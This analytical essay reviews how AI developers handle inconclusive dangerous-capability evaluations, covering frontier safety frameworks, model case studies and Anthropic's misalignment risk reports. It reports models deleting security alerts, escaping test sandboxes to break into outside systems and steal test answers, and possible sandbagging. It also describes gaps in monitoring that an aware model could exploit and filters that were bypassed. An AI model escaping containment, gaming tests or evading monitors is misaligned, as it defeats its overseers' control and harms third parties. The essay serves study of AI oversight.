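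Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework included an early checkpoint for AI research. If a model could not independently do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, Anthropic would consider the higher thresholds ruled out. If it could, Anthropic would begin testing for those thresholds and aim to have stronger security in place or nearly ready.

Developers also have to decide what to assume about updates they have not fully tested. Under version 2.2, a model needed a new full assessment if it was ahead of the last fully assessed model by the equivalent of a fourfold increase in computing power, or if six months of improvements in training and prompting had accumulated. Otherwise the earlier conclusion still applied. Because each model was compared with the last fully assessed one, a series of small improvements could add up to trigger a new assessment. Google makes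 a similar comparison, but repeats the full assessment only if the new abilities could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Meta presumes that a model with minor modifications has the same risk rating as the original, and requires at least equivalent safeguards.

In all these cases, companies reuse the last known answer when they don't have a new one. That is reasonable for a small update, but it also carries over any mistake in the original test. Google has a more cautious option for small releases to trusted testers. It may skip the full assessment if it judges the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold.

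Company insiders make the final decision. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk rating, and either can approve a deployment. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can accept or reject under the oversight of a board committee. Google refers only to "the appropriate governance function". Anthropic normally leaves the decision to its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparison with other developers' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the risk report.

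The table groups the main clauses by what happens when evidence is inconclusive. A company can appear in several groups because its rules differ by danger.

| Treatment | Framework | What the developer doesn't know | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as risk | Anthropic, version 2.2 (replaced) | Whether the model is far enough below a threshold | Stronger safeguards, as if it had crossed |
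| Counts as risk | Meta | How a model that passed the simple hacking tests does on the hard ones | Provisional "high" rating and no deployment |
| Counts as risk | Meta | Whether an advanced model can evade tests or monitoring | Further analysis to decide between a "high" and a "critical" rating |
| Counts as risk | Google | Whether a stealthy model could undermine human control | Periodic risk assessments, then safeguards if needed |
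| Counts as risk | OpenAI | How well a sandbagging model could really do | Better testing or a cautious upper estimate |
| Counts as clear | Amazon | Whether the model has crossed a threshold | No new safeguards |
| Counts as clear | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Whether AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress | The threshold remains uncrossed |
| Counts as clear | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Whether competitors are far behind or have strong safety measures | No duty to delay |
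| Changes nothing | OpenAI | How to measure a model's ability to survive and copy itself | Research, but no threshold |
| Changes nothing | Meta | How to test for dangers from AI-controlled machinery | Research, but no risk rating |
| Too vague to class | Google and OpenAI, general rules | Whether the model has reached a threshold | Depends on how the company reads "indicates" or "reach" |
| Too vague to class | Anthropic, version 3.4, general standard | Whether it can make a strong argument for safety | Disclosure and a decision by executives |
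| Too vague to class | xAI and Microsoft | Whether the model is dangerous enough to need more protection | Depends on the company's judgement |

The wording of the standard of proof also varies, from "suggests" in Meta's rule on biological weapons to "demonstrate" in Amazon's, and none of these words has a stated probability.

### Risks that nobody can measure yet

A developer can apply these rules only to dangers it has decided to track. OpenAI fully tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path to severe harm, and the harm must be severe enough, impossible with older tools alone, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The danger must also be measurable, which means OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for harm.

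This condition can exclude a danger because people understand it poorly. A danger without a suitable test does not become a tracked category, so it has no threshold for a model to cross. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a disaster at 1% for a danger it can test for, and between 0.1% and 10% for one it cannot. The first gets thresholds and required safeguards, while the second may get only a research programme, even though it could be ten times as likely to cause a disaster.

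OpenAI's treatment of autonomous replication, the ability to survive, spread and resist shutdown without human help, is one example. OpenAI used to include replication in a tracked category called Model Autonomy. In 2025 it moved replication to its "Research Categories", which also include nuclear and radiological weapons, because, it said, the account of how replication could lead to harm was not mature enough. It promised to develop that account, improve the tests and share summaries of its findings where feasible.

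OpenAI's framework still addresses these dangers in part. For example, it requires a report on safeguards against misalignment when a model has High or Critical abilities in a tracked category and there is evidence that it can also work independently for long periods. But this protection applies only to models that are already dangerous in a way OpenAI can measure.

Meta has a milder version of the condition. It requires a plausible path to catastrophe that it can simulate, which it says "ensures an implementable, evidence-led approach". It leaves out several dangers, including drone swarm attacks, AI that copies itself out of the company's control, and a gradual loss of people's ability to oversee AI, because the methods for evaluating them are "too nascent". Yet the same framework allows a "critical" rating for a model that introduces new catastrophic risks which Meta "cannot adequately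 characterize or bound with current methods". The clause also requires the model to enable a threat scenario that would otherwise be impossible, so it is unclear how far the clause covers the dangers Meta left out.

The developers' reason is serious. If no test can detect when a model crosses a threshold, staff have no consistent way to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. A company that had to treat every imaginable danger as real until it was disproved might never be able to release anything. Anthropic used similar reasoning in version 2.2 of its framework, which left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because the company decided it was not well enough understood. Cohere, a smaller developer, rejected nuclear risks and self-replication because studies of them lacked "methodological maturity", according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

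However, a company can act on a danger before it has a precise test for it. When a model reaches Google's threshold for stealthy models, the response starts with regular assessments, so a false alarm is much less disruptive than a halt to development would be. A crude test can help too. For drones, Meta suggests asking a model to fly one in a simple simulation and land it on a particular piece of furniture. If the model fails, Meta may conclude that it could not do so in the real world, without knowing exactly how skilled a dangerous model would be.

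### Risks that nobody has named

A company's framework may omit dangers that nobody at the company has thought of. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, examined whether companies promise to look for such dangers. The researchers scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs its decisions, with equal weight for each area. A vague promise such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm one.

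Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Amazon and Microsoft 18% each, and xAI 16%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means that companies could have closed much of the gap by adopting measures that at least one competitor already had.

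Every company scored between 0% and 10% on finding previously unknown kinds of risk. The researchers looked for a commitment to open-ended red-teaming, in which testers explore what a model can do without a fixed list of dangers. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 indicated that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and Nvidia said it might test for "emerging risks", but none committed to a process for discovering new categories. Nine of the 12 companies also scored 10% or less on watching for new risks after release.

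The overall ranking deserves some caution. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%, because it considered evidence beyond the frameworks. The result for unknown risks depends less on such choices, because no weighting of scores between 0% and 10% could produce a high score. However, these scores cover written promises, and a company may do more than it promises. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but the researchers did not want to assume it still did this if its framework did not mention it.

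The scores also predate some important revisions. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2, and Meta's 21% is for its original framework. At the time, no company scored above 10% for setting numerical standards for its safeguards against misuse. Meta now gives an example of such a standard for biology, under which its model should refuse or safely answer at least 80% of a set of hazardous questions, and at least 40% when testers use typical methods to bypass the safeguards.

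Meta's new framework also describes periodic exercises, including workshops with experts, to identify new catastrophic outcomes and how they could occur. If the experts find any, Meta will design tests for them. These exercises are partly a search for unnamed risks, but a workshop relies on people imagining a danger in advance. Open-ended testing might reveal one that nobody expected.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a stronger requirement. For each threshold, Anthropic had to make "a compelling case" that it was not overlooking any route to harm that carried substantial risk. A gap in its list of routes could therefore count against a model, although the rule applied only to types of harm that already had a threshold. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to publish its criteria for deciding which catastrophic risks to assess.

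## What have developers done when they could not rule a danger out?

Anthropic and OpenAI have several times added safeguards to a model without knowing whether it needed them. They did this because of biological weapons risks in 2025 and hacking risks in 2026. But when they were unsure whether a model could automate AI research or work alone for long periods, they decided that it had not reached the threshold.

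### Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People without Claude averaged 25% and people with Opus 4 averaged 63%, which Anthropic reported as a 2.53-fold improvement.

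Anthropic's own analysis had put the acceptable limit at a 2.8-fold improvement. Opus 4's result of 2.53 was below that, but the company decided it was too close to rule the danger out. That was sensible with groups this small. If the group without Claude had averaged 20% instead of 25%, the same 63% would have been a 3.15-fold improvement. Anthropic had also set a threshold for significant additional risk at a fivefold improvement, but no model could have reached it in this trial, because a group that starts at 25% can improve fourfold at most.

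Other results were mixed. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic took a score below 50% to mean that stronger safeguards were unnecessary and one above 80% to mean that they were needed. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, short of the 27 that would have raised concern, and everyone in the planning exercise made critical errors. Anthropic also did not know how much a better plan on paper would help someone build a real weapon.

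Anthropic released Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes this as a precaution and says the company was still determining whether the model needed them. Anthropic had little choice, though, because its policy required the safeguards even if the result was inconclusive, as it noted in the announcement. It had acted more voluntarily after the previous model, when it chose to build the protections for its next model whether or not that model turned out to need them.

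The protections included software that scans conversations as they happen and blocks weapons work. Anthropic expected this to need a "moderate" amount of extra computing and to block some legitimate questions. It also put in place more than 100 security controls against theft of the model, such as requiring two people to authorise access to it. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold, but its current policy commits it to keeping them.

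Anthropic kept the baseline safeguards for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model. The model's 1.70-fold improvement in the planning exercise was well below the limit, although Anthropic had tested an earlier and probably weaker version. On the virology tasks it scored 55% and 63.5%, both in the middle zone where Anthropic's rules called for more evaluation. Anthropic was reassured that both scores were below the rule-in line, an easier standard than the one it applied to Opus 4. The threshold also covered chemical weapons, but Anthropic ran no tests of its own for these and relied on analysis by British and American government institutes. Its new filters at first covered only biology.

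### ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, could search the web, operate a browser and run code for its user. In most biology tests it looked little more dangerous than its predecessors. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it did not beat earlier models on virology questions, and it scored below the median expert at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

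The agent did better when the task was to gather scattered information. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio gave it ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while OpenAI's o3 model averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which makes the gap look bigger. The agent did worse than o3 on two other tests, but those low scores are weak evidence of what it could do, because it had apparently changed during the testing and begun answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, without its usual long series of searches.

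Seven outside experts then spent three to five hours each with a version of the agent without safeguards. They thought it could greatly help graduate students who had laboratory experience. They also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. OpenAI's threshold was about novices, and none of this showed whether a novice could cause severe harm with the agent's help.

OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met its High threshold for biology, but it treated the model as High anyway. It argued that the previous models were already close to the threshold and that each new one was slightly better than the last, so a developer that waits for one large jump could cross a threshold in small steps without noticing.

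The new safeguards included refusing prompts that might be about bioweapons and flagging risky requests for expert review, according to Fortune (2025). When GPT-5 came out the next month, OpenAI again said that it lacked definitive evidence and applied the same safeguards. In February 2026, it was still treating new models as High in biology. Reusing the safeguards presumably took much less work than building them.

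### Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The company had chosen benchmark scores below which it could easily answer no, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached them. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on staff impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought Opus 4.6 could do the job with current or near-future scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and organise its work.

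None of the 16 staff surveyed said the model could do the job, but some thought it could with sufficiently powerful scaffolding. In one automated test, an experimental scaffold had already more than doubled the model's performance. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* confirms that the survey carried a lot of weight. Even if the 16 were a random sample, zero yes answers would be consistent with up to 17% of all staff saying yes. The staff's opinion is worth having because they know more about the job than any benchmark can capture, but they also work for the company that wanted to release the model.

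Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but repeated a warning it had given for its previous model that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have required ASL-3 security and a written case explaining how Anthropic had reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own aims. Anthropic did most of this anyway. Opus 4.6 already had ASL-3 security, and Anthropic had promised to write such a report for every model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to depend on "difficult and subjective assessments".

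It was harder to decide whether the same model had reached Anthropic's next biological threshold, which called for protections beyond ASL-3. In a trial with experts, Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than its predecessor and still made errors that would have ruined the work. Anthropic judged that the model was below this threshold too, but admitted to "a substantial degree of uncertainty", partly because secrecy limits what it can learn about potential attackers. The rule on inconclusive results was still in force, and a close result had been enough to trigger it for Opus 4. This time Anthropic ruled out the threshold, though it said that doing so was "less clear" than it would like.

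Opus 4.6 scored nearly 100% on one of Anthropic's main hacking benchmarks, and the company said its current tests could no longer track progress. Anthropic had no formal threshold for hacking, so its policy did not require it to respond, but it still promised harder tests and better monitoring.

Anthropic disclosed that, under time pressure, it had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing Opus 4.6. A model with bad intentions could have interfered with its own assessment. Anthropic did not think this was a significant risk, because it had found no evidence of such intentions.

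### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in the same month. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity, a level that includes the ability to automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It was also the first to set off all three tests that OpenAI used as early alarms. One of these tests measured whether models could break into simulated networks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the new model passed 12 of 15 scenarios, up from eight for its predecessor.

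A pass meant succeeding at least once in 16 attempts, so a model that succeeded only 10% of the time would usually pass. That standard is reasonable for a warning, and OpenAI did not treat three warnings as proof. The simulated networks lacked the defenders and monitoring that a well-protected target would have. The security lab Irregular also tested the model on a set of realistic multi-stage attacks, and the model completed none of them. But in one of OpenAI's scenarios, the model set off too many alerts, found a key left in a log, deleted the alerts and finished the attack.

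OpenAI concluded that it could not be certain the model was High but could not rule it out, and it added the safeguards. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful in public and posted that this was the first model that "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI's precautions restricted some legitimate users. People who often do risky security work had to verify their identity to keep full access, and OpenAI sent some requests to a weaker model. When OpenAI tested its monitoring software on deliberately difficult examples, only 24% of the answers the software flagged were really in the risky categories. Outside testers spent more than 3,500 hours attacking the software and found six prompts that reliably got past it. OpenAI decided it could fix these weaknesses after release.

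### The dispute over long-range autonomy

OpenAI's framework also has safeguards to stop a misaligned model from deceiving the company or sabotaging its research. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. If so, OpenAI may have broken a California law that took effect in January and requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

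OpenAI replied that these safeguards are needed only when a model combines High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. A spokesperson said GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities based on proxy evaluations", and that internal experts had confirmed this. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card.

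Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. In the Midas Project's own account, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher writes that Mowshowitz and another commentator, Steven Adler, agreed with Calvin. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that a reader could take the framework to require the safeguards for every High cyber model used internally. Whatever OpenAI had originally meant, it published the clarification with the model, too late to guide the decision.

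Even on OpenAI's reading, the question remained whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test or threshold for this and relied on substitutes such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. The blog post *ChatGPT Agent* had pointed out in July 2025 that OpenAI did not seem to measure autonomy at all. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this ability, since an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work.

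Some evidence in OpenAI's own system card supports the Midas Project. OpenAI wrote that the hacking results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and testers at a US government centre found that the model was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. This doesn't show that the model could carry out a secret plan inside OpenAI. But OpenAI asked whether the model had demonstrated autonomy, while for hacking it asked whether the ability could be ruled out. If OpenAI had also asked whether autonomy could be ruled out, it would probably have needed the extra safeguards.

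Those safeguards might have taken a lot of work. OpenAI was already monitoring its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact, and it said this would not be adequate for the formal report on internal risks. It would probably have had to build a better monitoring system before using the model widely in its own research.

California's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation. In July, two newer OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test they were taking. They reportedly operated on their own for days (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*). Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The incident suggests that "not autonomous enough" was a safe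 assumption for five months at most, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model.

### Gemini 3 Deep Think

Google's early-warning thresholds can only work if Google tests the model that people are using. On 12 February 2026, it released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on a benchmark of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any.

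A spokesperson said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had run more safety tests and found the update safe to release. Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this new model, which is plausible but unproven. Skill at abstract puzzles is also not dangerous in itself. But Google released the update on the basis of the old result, and for that week outsiders could not tell whether it had skipped new tests or withheld their results.

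### The models of autumn 2026

After the Hugging Face breach, several experts told Nolan that OpenAI's models seemed to have reached Critical, its highest level for hacking. OpenAI says a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems without human help, or invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Johnston thought the severity wording left room for dispute. OpenAI did not say whether the models met the standard, and promised a technical report.

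OpenAI's answer for Astra changed from "we cannot rule it out" to "yes" within weeks. OpenAI still released the model in September and described it as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed (OpenAI, 2026). The new restrictions included stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model and more monitoring, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

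Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.1, the general-use version of its September model, won't do certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. In June, Mowshowitz had complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable 5 users were sent to an older model for a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions, and that they had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. He still thought Fable 5 was obviously the best model available.

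For the more advanced weapons threshold, which concerns replacing rare experts, Anthropic again decided that Mythos 5.1 did not reach it. In an outside review of the public evidence, MCNAIR found that this decision depended mostly on tests run by people, in which the model showed poor strategic judgement and gave badly calibrated advice. The newest automated test MCNAIR could find for this threshold dated from May. The answer had come to depend on expert opinion, as it had with Opus 4.6 and AI research.

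### Did the cost of safeguards make the difference?

| Danger | Model | How the developer treated its doubt | What caution cost, or would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping novices make biological weapons | Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent | As risk | Filters, tighter security and some blocked questions |
| Hacking, High level | GPT-5.3-Codex | As risk | Identity checks and false alarms |
| Hacking, Critical level | GPT-6 Astra | As risk, until tests confirmed it | Isolation, encryption and monitoring |
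| Automating AI research | Claude Opus 4.6 | As clear, but with a report anyway | Mainly the report |
| More advanced biological weapons | Claude Opus 4.6 | As clear | Protections beyond ASL-3 |
| Misbehaviour inside the company | GPT-5.3-Codex | As clear | Probably better monitoring before wide internal use |
| Hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | No set consequence | Nothing required |

The type of danger explains only part of this pattern, because companies counted doubts about biology as risk in some cases but not in others. The burden of taking precautions fits the pattern better. Companies tended to count an unknown as risk when they had suitable safeguards, or nearly had them, and could still release the product. They tended to clear the model when the next step would have required protections they had not yet built. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy,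 said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

The strength of the evidence also varied, so a company that ignored cost might have made many of the same choices. Opus 4 came close to Anthropic's limit, and GPT-5.3-Codex set off every alarm for hacking, whereas Opus 4.6 helped experts slightly less than the model before it. Cost also doesn't easily explain Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical even though that rating obliged it to specify stronger safeguards before continuing development. The rating came a few weeks after a very public breach, which may have made a lower one hard to defend.

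GPT-5.3-Codex offers the clearest comparison because OpenAI assessed the same model for hacking and autonomy at the same time. OpenAI had three purpose-built tests for hacking and only substitutes for autonomy, yet it required less certainty before dismissing the danger from autonomy. The strength of the evidence does not easily explain this difference. It would make sense if cost mattered, but OpenAI has not published an estimate of what the extra safeguards would have cost.

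## How do Anthropic's risk reports turn uncertainty into a rating?

Under its old policy, Anthropic had to answer a yes-or-no question about each danger, and by early 2026 it often couldn't. Since February 2026 it has published a risk report every three to six months instead. In each one it describes the main dangers, its models and its safeguards, then sums up the remaining risk in a few words, such as "very low". Doubt about the evidence can make a rating worse. Under the old policy, doubt automatically triggered specific safeguards, but a worse rating does not.

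### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

When Anthropic announced the change, it said it had hoped that the old policy's thresholds would force its own staff to have safeguards ready before launching a model, and that other companies would adopt similar policies. When a model reached a threshold, Anthropic would add the safeguards and use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act too.

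The first two hopes partly came true. Anthropic built better filters, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months. The hope of persuading others mostly failed, which Anthropic blames partly on a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes weren't strong evidence that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported didn't settle the question.

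The company added safeguards anyway, but found that "internal uncertainty translates into a weak external case" for action by the whole industry. This is plausible, because outsiders can infer less from safeguards when ambiguous models get them too. Suppose that ten models in a hundred are demonstrably dangerous and forty more are ambiguous. If a company adds safeguards to all fifty, only one in five protected models is demonstrably dangerous, whereas all of them would be if it protected only the ten.

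That explains why Anthropic struggled to persuade others, but it loosened its own rules for two further reasons. Politicians had become less interested in safety rules, and the safeguards at the next levels looked extremely hard for one company to build. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described the security needed to protect models from the world's most capable hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

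The burden of responding to an ambiguous result therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the ambiguity itself. Anthropic had already handled one ambiguous case, Claude Opus 4, under the old rule, and says it put the safeguards in place at "reasonable costs". At the next level, an ambiguous result could have forced Anthropic to stop work because of a model that was in fact harmless.

Holden Karnofsky defends the rewrite by arguing that the old policy put pressure on staff to declare models incapable. His argument is strongest when staff are unsure what a model can do. If saying "we can't tell" would halt the company, they have a strong reason to decide that they can tell. Admitting doubt has less serious consequences under the new policy, so the company's reports should be more honest.

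Critics object that the doubt now has too little effect. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode listed the rewrite among his complaints about Anthropic because it dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. In his earlier *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz accepted that a company's own plans could differ from what it recommends for the industry, but thought Anthropic should at least be trying very hard to do what it wants to be required of everyone.

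Both sides could be right about the effects, since a policy can make doubt easier to admit while removing the consequences that admitting it used to have. A lot then depends on how well the reports disclose doubts.

### The ratings

In its first report under the new policy, from February 2026, Anthropic rated four dangers:

| Danger | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by an AI model with access to an organisation's systems | "Very low but not negligible" |
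| Automated research that speeds up technology dangerously | "Very low" |
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" |
| New types of chemical and biological weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |

For each danger, Anthropic promised to consider both how much risk its models add to the risk from other developers' models and how much risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. The added risk can be low even when the industry is very dangerous, because one more risky model may not change the total much.

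Anthropic quantified the size of the harm it had in mind, prioritising kinds of sabotage that could make a global catastrophe at least 50% more likely. But a rating also depends on how likely the sabotage is. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the August edition, Mowshowitz doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions.

### From eight claims to one rating

The most explicit argument is in the August 2026 report's section on misalignment. Anthropic counts a model as misaligned when it computes something that could influence its output and that a fully informed, reasonable person would find, for example, unethical or clearly objectionable. The section is about models that might use their access inside an organisation to do serious damage. Anthropic lists eight ways they could do this, including corrupting safety research, hiding back doors in code and copying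 themselves out of the company's control.

Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds: known misalignment; unknown pervasive misalignment, which would appear across a wide range of situations; and unknown context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. The risk from each kind is the probability that it exists, times the expected harm if it does, times the share of that harm that nobody prevents. The total risk is the sum of the three.

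Anthropic fills in this formula with words:

| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | How much harm would it do? | Would anyone prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes | "Low" expected harm (Claim 2) | "Likely" (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | "Very unlikely" (Claim 3) | No separate claim | "Somewhat likely" (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | "Low" expected harm, covering both questions (Claim 4) | See left | "Likely" (Claim 5) |

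Some invented numbers show how the formula works. For known misalignment, the chance that it exists is 100%. Suppose there is a 0.05% chance that it would cause a catastrophe if nobody intervened, and a 20% chance that nobody would. The risk is then 100% × 0.05% × 20%, or 0.01%. For unknown pervasive misalignment, suppose the chance that it exists is 1% and the other two figures are 5% and 50%, which gives 0.025%. For the context-dependent kind, 30%, 0.2% and 20% give 0.012%. The three risks add up to 0.047%, or about one in 2,100.

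Pervasive misalignment accounts for more than half of this total, even though it is the least likely to exist. If its probability were 5% instead of 1%, the total would triple. Nobody can measure that probability directly, because by definition it concerns misalignment that Anthropic hasn't found.

The other three claims support the calculation. Claim 1 is that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning they would struggle to hide misbehaviour from Anthropic's checks. Claim 7 is that the list of eight routes to harm is good enough, and Claim 8 is that deliberately engineered misalignment poses a low risk.

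Mowshowitz thinks Claim 7 is wrong. A developer that names eight dangers and explains how it has dealt with each has shown little about how it would handle a ninth, because it prepared for those eight. The eight would be better evidence if Anthropic had designed its defences without considering them, much as researchers hold back some data to test a model.

### Misalignment that nobody has found

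Anthropic supports Claim 3, that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, with four lines of evidence. It didn't find this kind of misalignment in earlier models. When its researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave, the results suggested that ordinary training was "somewhat unlikely" to cause the same problem without anyone noticing. The training of the current models also seemed "somewhat unlikely" to have caused it. The company also ran an alignment assessment, a large set of tests and investigations of a model's behaviour, which would probably have found the misalignment if it were there.

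None of these arguments alone justifies a rating below "unlikely", but Anthropic combines them to reach "very unlikely". That step is valid if the arguments are largely independent. Suppose there is initially a 20% chance that the misalignment exists, and each line of evidence is three times as likely if the misalignment doesn't exist as if it does. Four independent lines would reduce the chance to 0.3%. If all four depended on the same assumption and would fail together, they would count for about as much as one, and the chance would fall only to 7.7%.

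A clean record for earlier models and a clean assessment of the current ones are both much less reassuring if models can hide misalignment well. Claim 1 is therefore about how well the other tests can detect misalignment. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

The evidence for Claim 1 is that models are bad at several skills that hiding requires, such as reasoning without writing it down, disguising their actions and choosing when to misbehave. But this evidence comes from tests too, and a model that was good enough at hiding might hide that skill. The argument still has some value, because a model would probably hide things clumsily before it could hide them well, and tests could catch it at that stage. However, Anthropic lists as a limitation that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale", in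 which case there might be no clumsy stage.

Mowshowitz broadly accepts Claim 3 for now, because he thinks Anthropic would probably notice pervasive misalignment. He is more worried that staff know what the alignment assessment measures and may end up training models to do well on it. Claude raised a similar concern in its review of the argument, which Anthropic included in the report.

If a model is misaligned, Anthropic relies partly on the argument that the model would probably have to try something harmful many times, and that monitoring would catch at least one attempt. If monitoring caught one attempt in eight, Anthropic would have a 93% chance of catching a model that tried 20 times, but only a 33% chance of catching one that tried three times.

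The monitoring has gaps. One of the main monitors covers a 25% sample of potentially consequential actions models take with the most common coding tools. A second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the real problems. Staff then read around 50 transcripts a week. Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of what the monitoring misses. Such a model could make twenty attempts without raising the chance of detection much.

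### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's rating for this danger began with Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, a practice run for the reports that followed. Its wording has changed as follows:

| Date | Main models assessed | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | "very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
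| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2 | "low" |

By April, Anthropic thought the risk had risen but was still "very low", so it had to add a clause noting the increase. It also warned that it would need to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low.

Anthropic changed the rating itself in August. In its September system card, it said the change reflected its "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures". On 30 July, it had disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them online.

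The incidents also raised doubts about how well Anthropic could detect such behaviour. It found them only by going back through about 141,000 test transcripts, and that search missed a fourth break-in, from January, which was discovered in August when staff were collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no other cases as serious. This suggests that such break-ins were rare. But Anthropic's case for a low rating depends on noticing this behaviour, and Mowshowitz points out that the company did not notice the break-ins when they happened.

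The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic nevertheless held that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". A low rating can be consistent with doubt about the argument behind it. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe is 0.01% if Anthropic's argument is sound and 1% if it isn't. Someone who is 99% sure of the argument should put the overall chance at about 0.02%, while someone who is 90% sure should put it at about 0.11%, more than five times as high. Most of that 0.11% comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so the rating depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe would be in that case.

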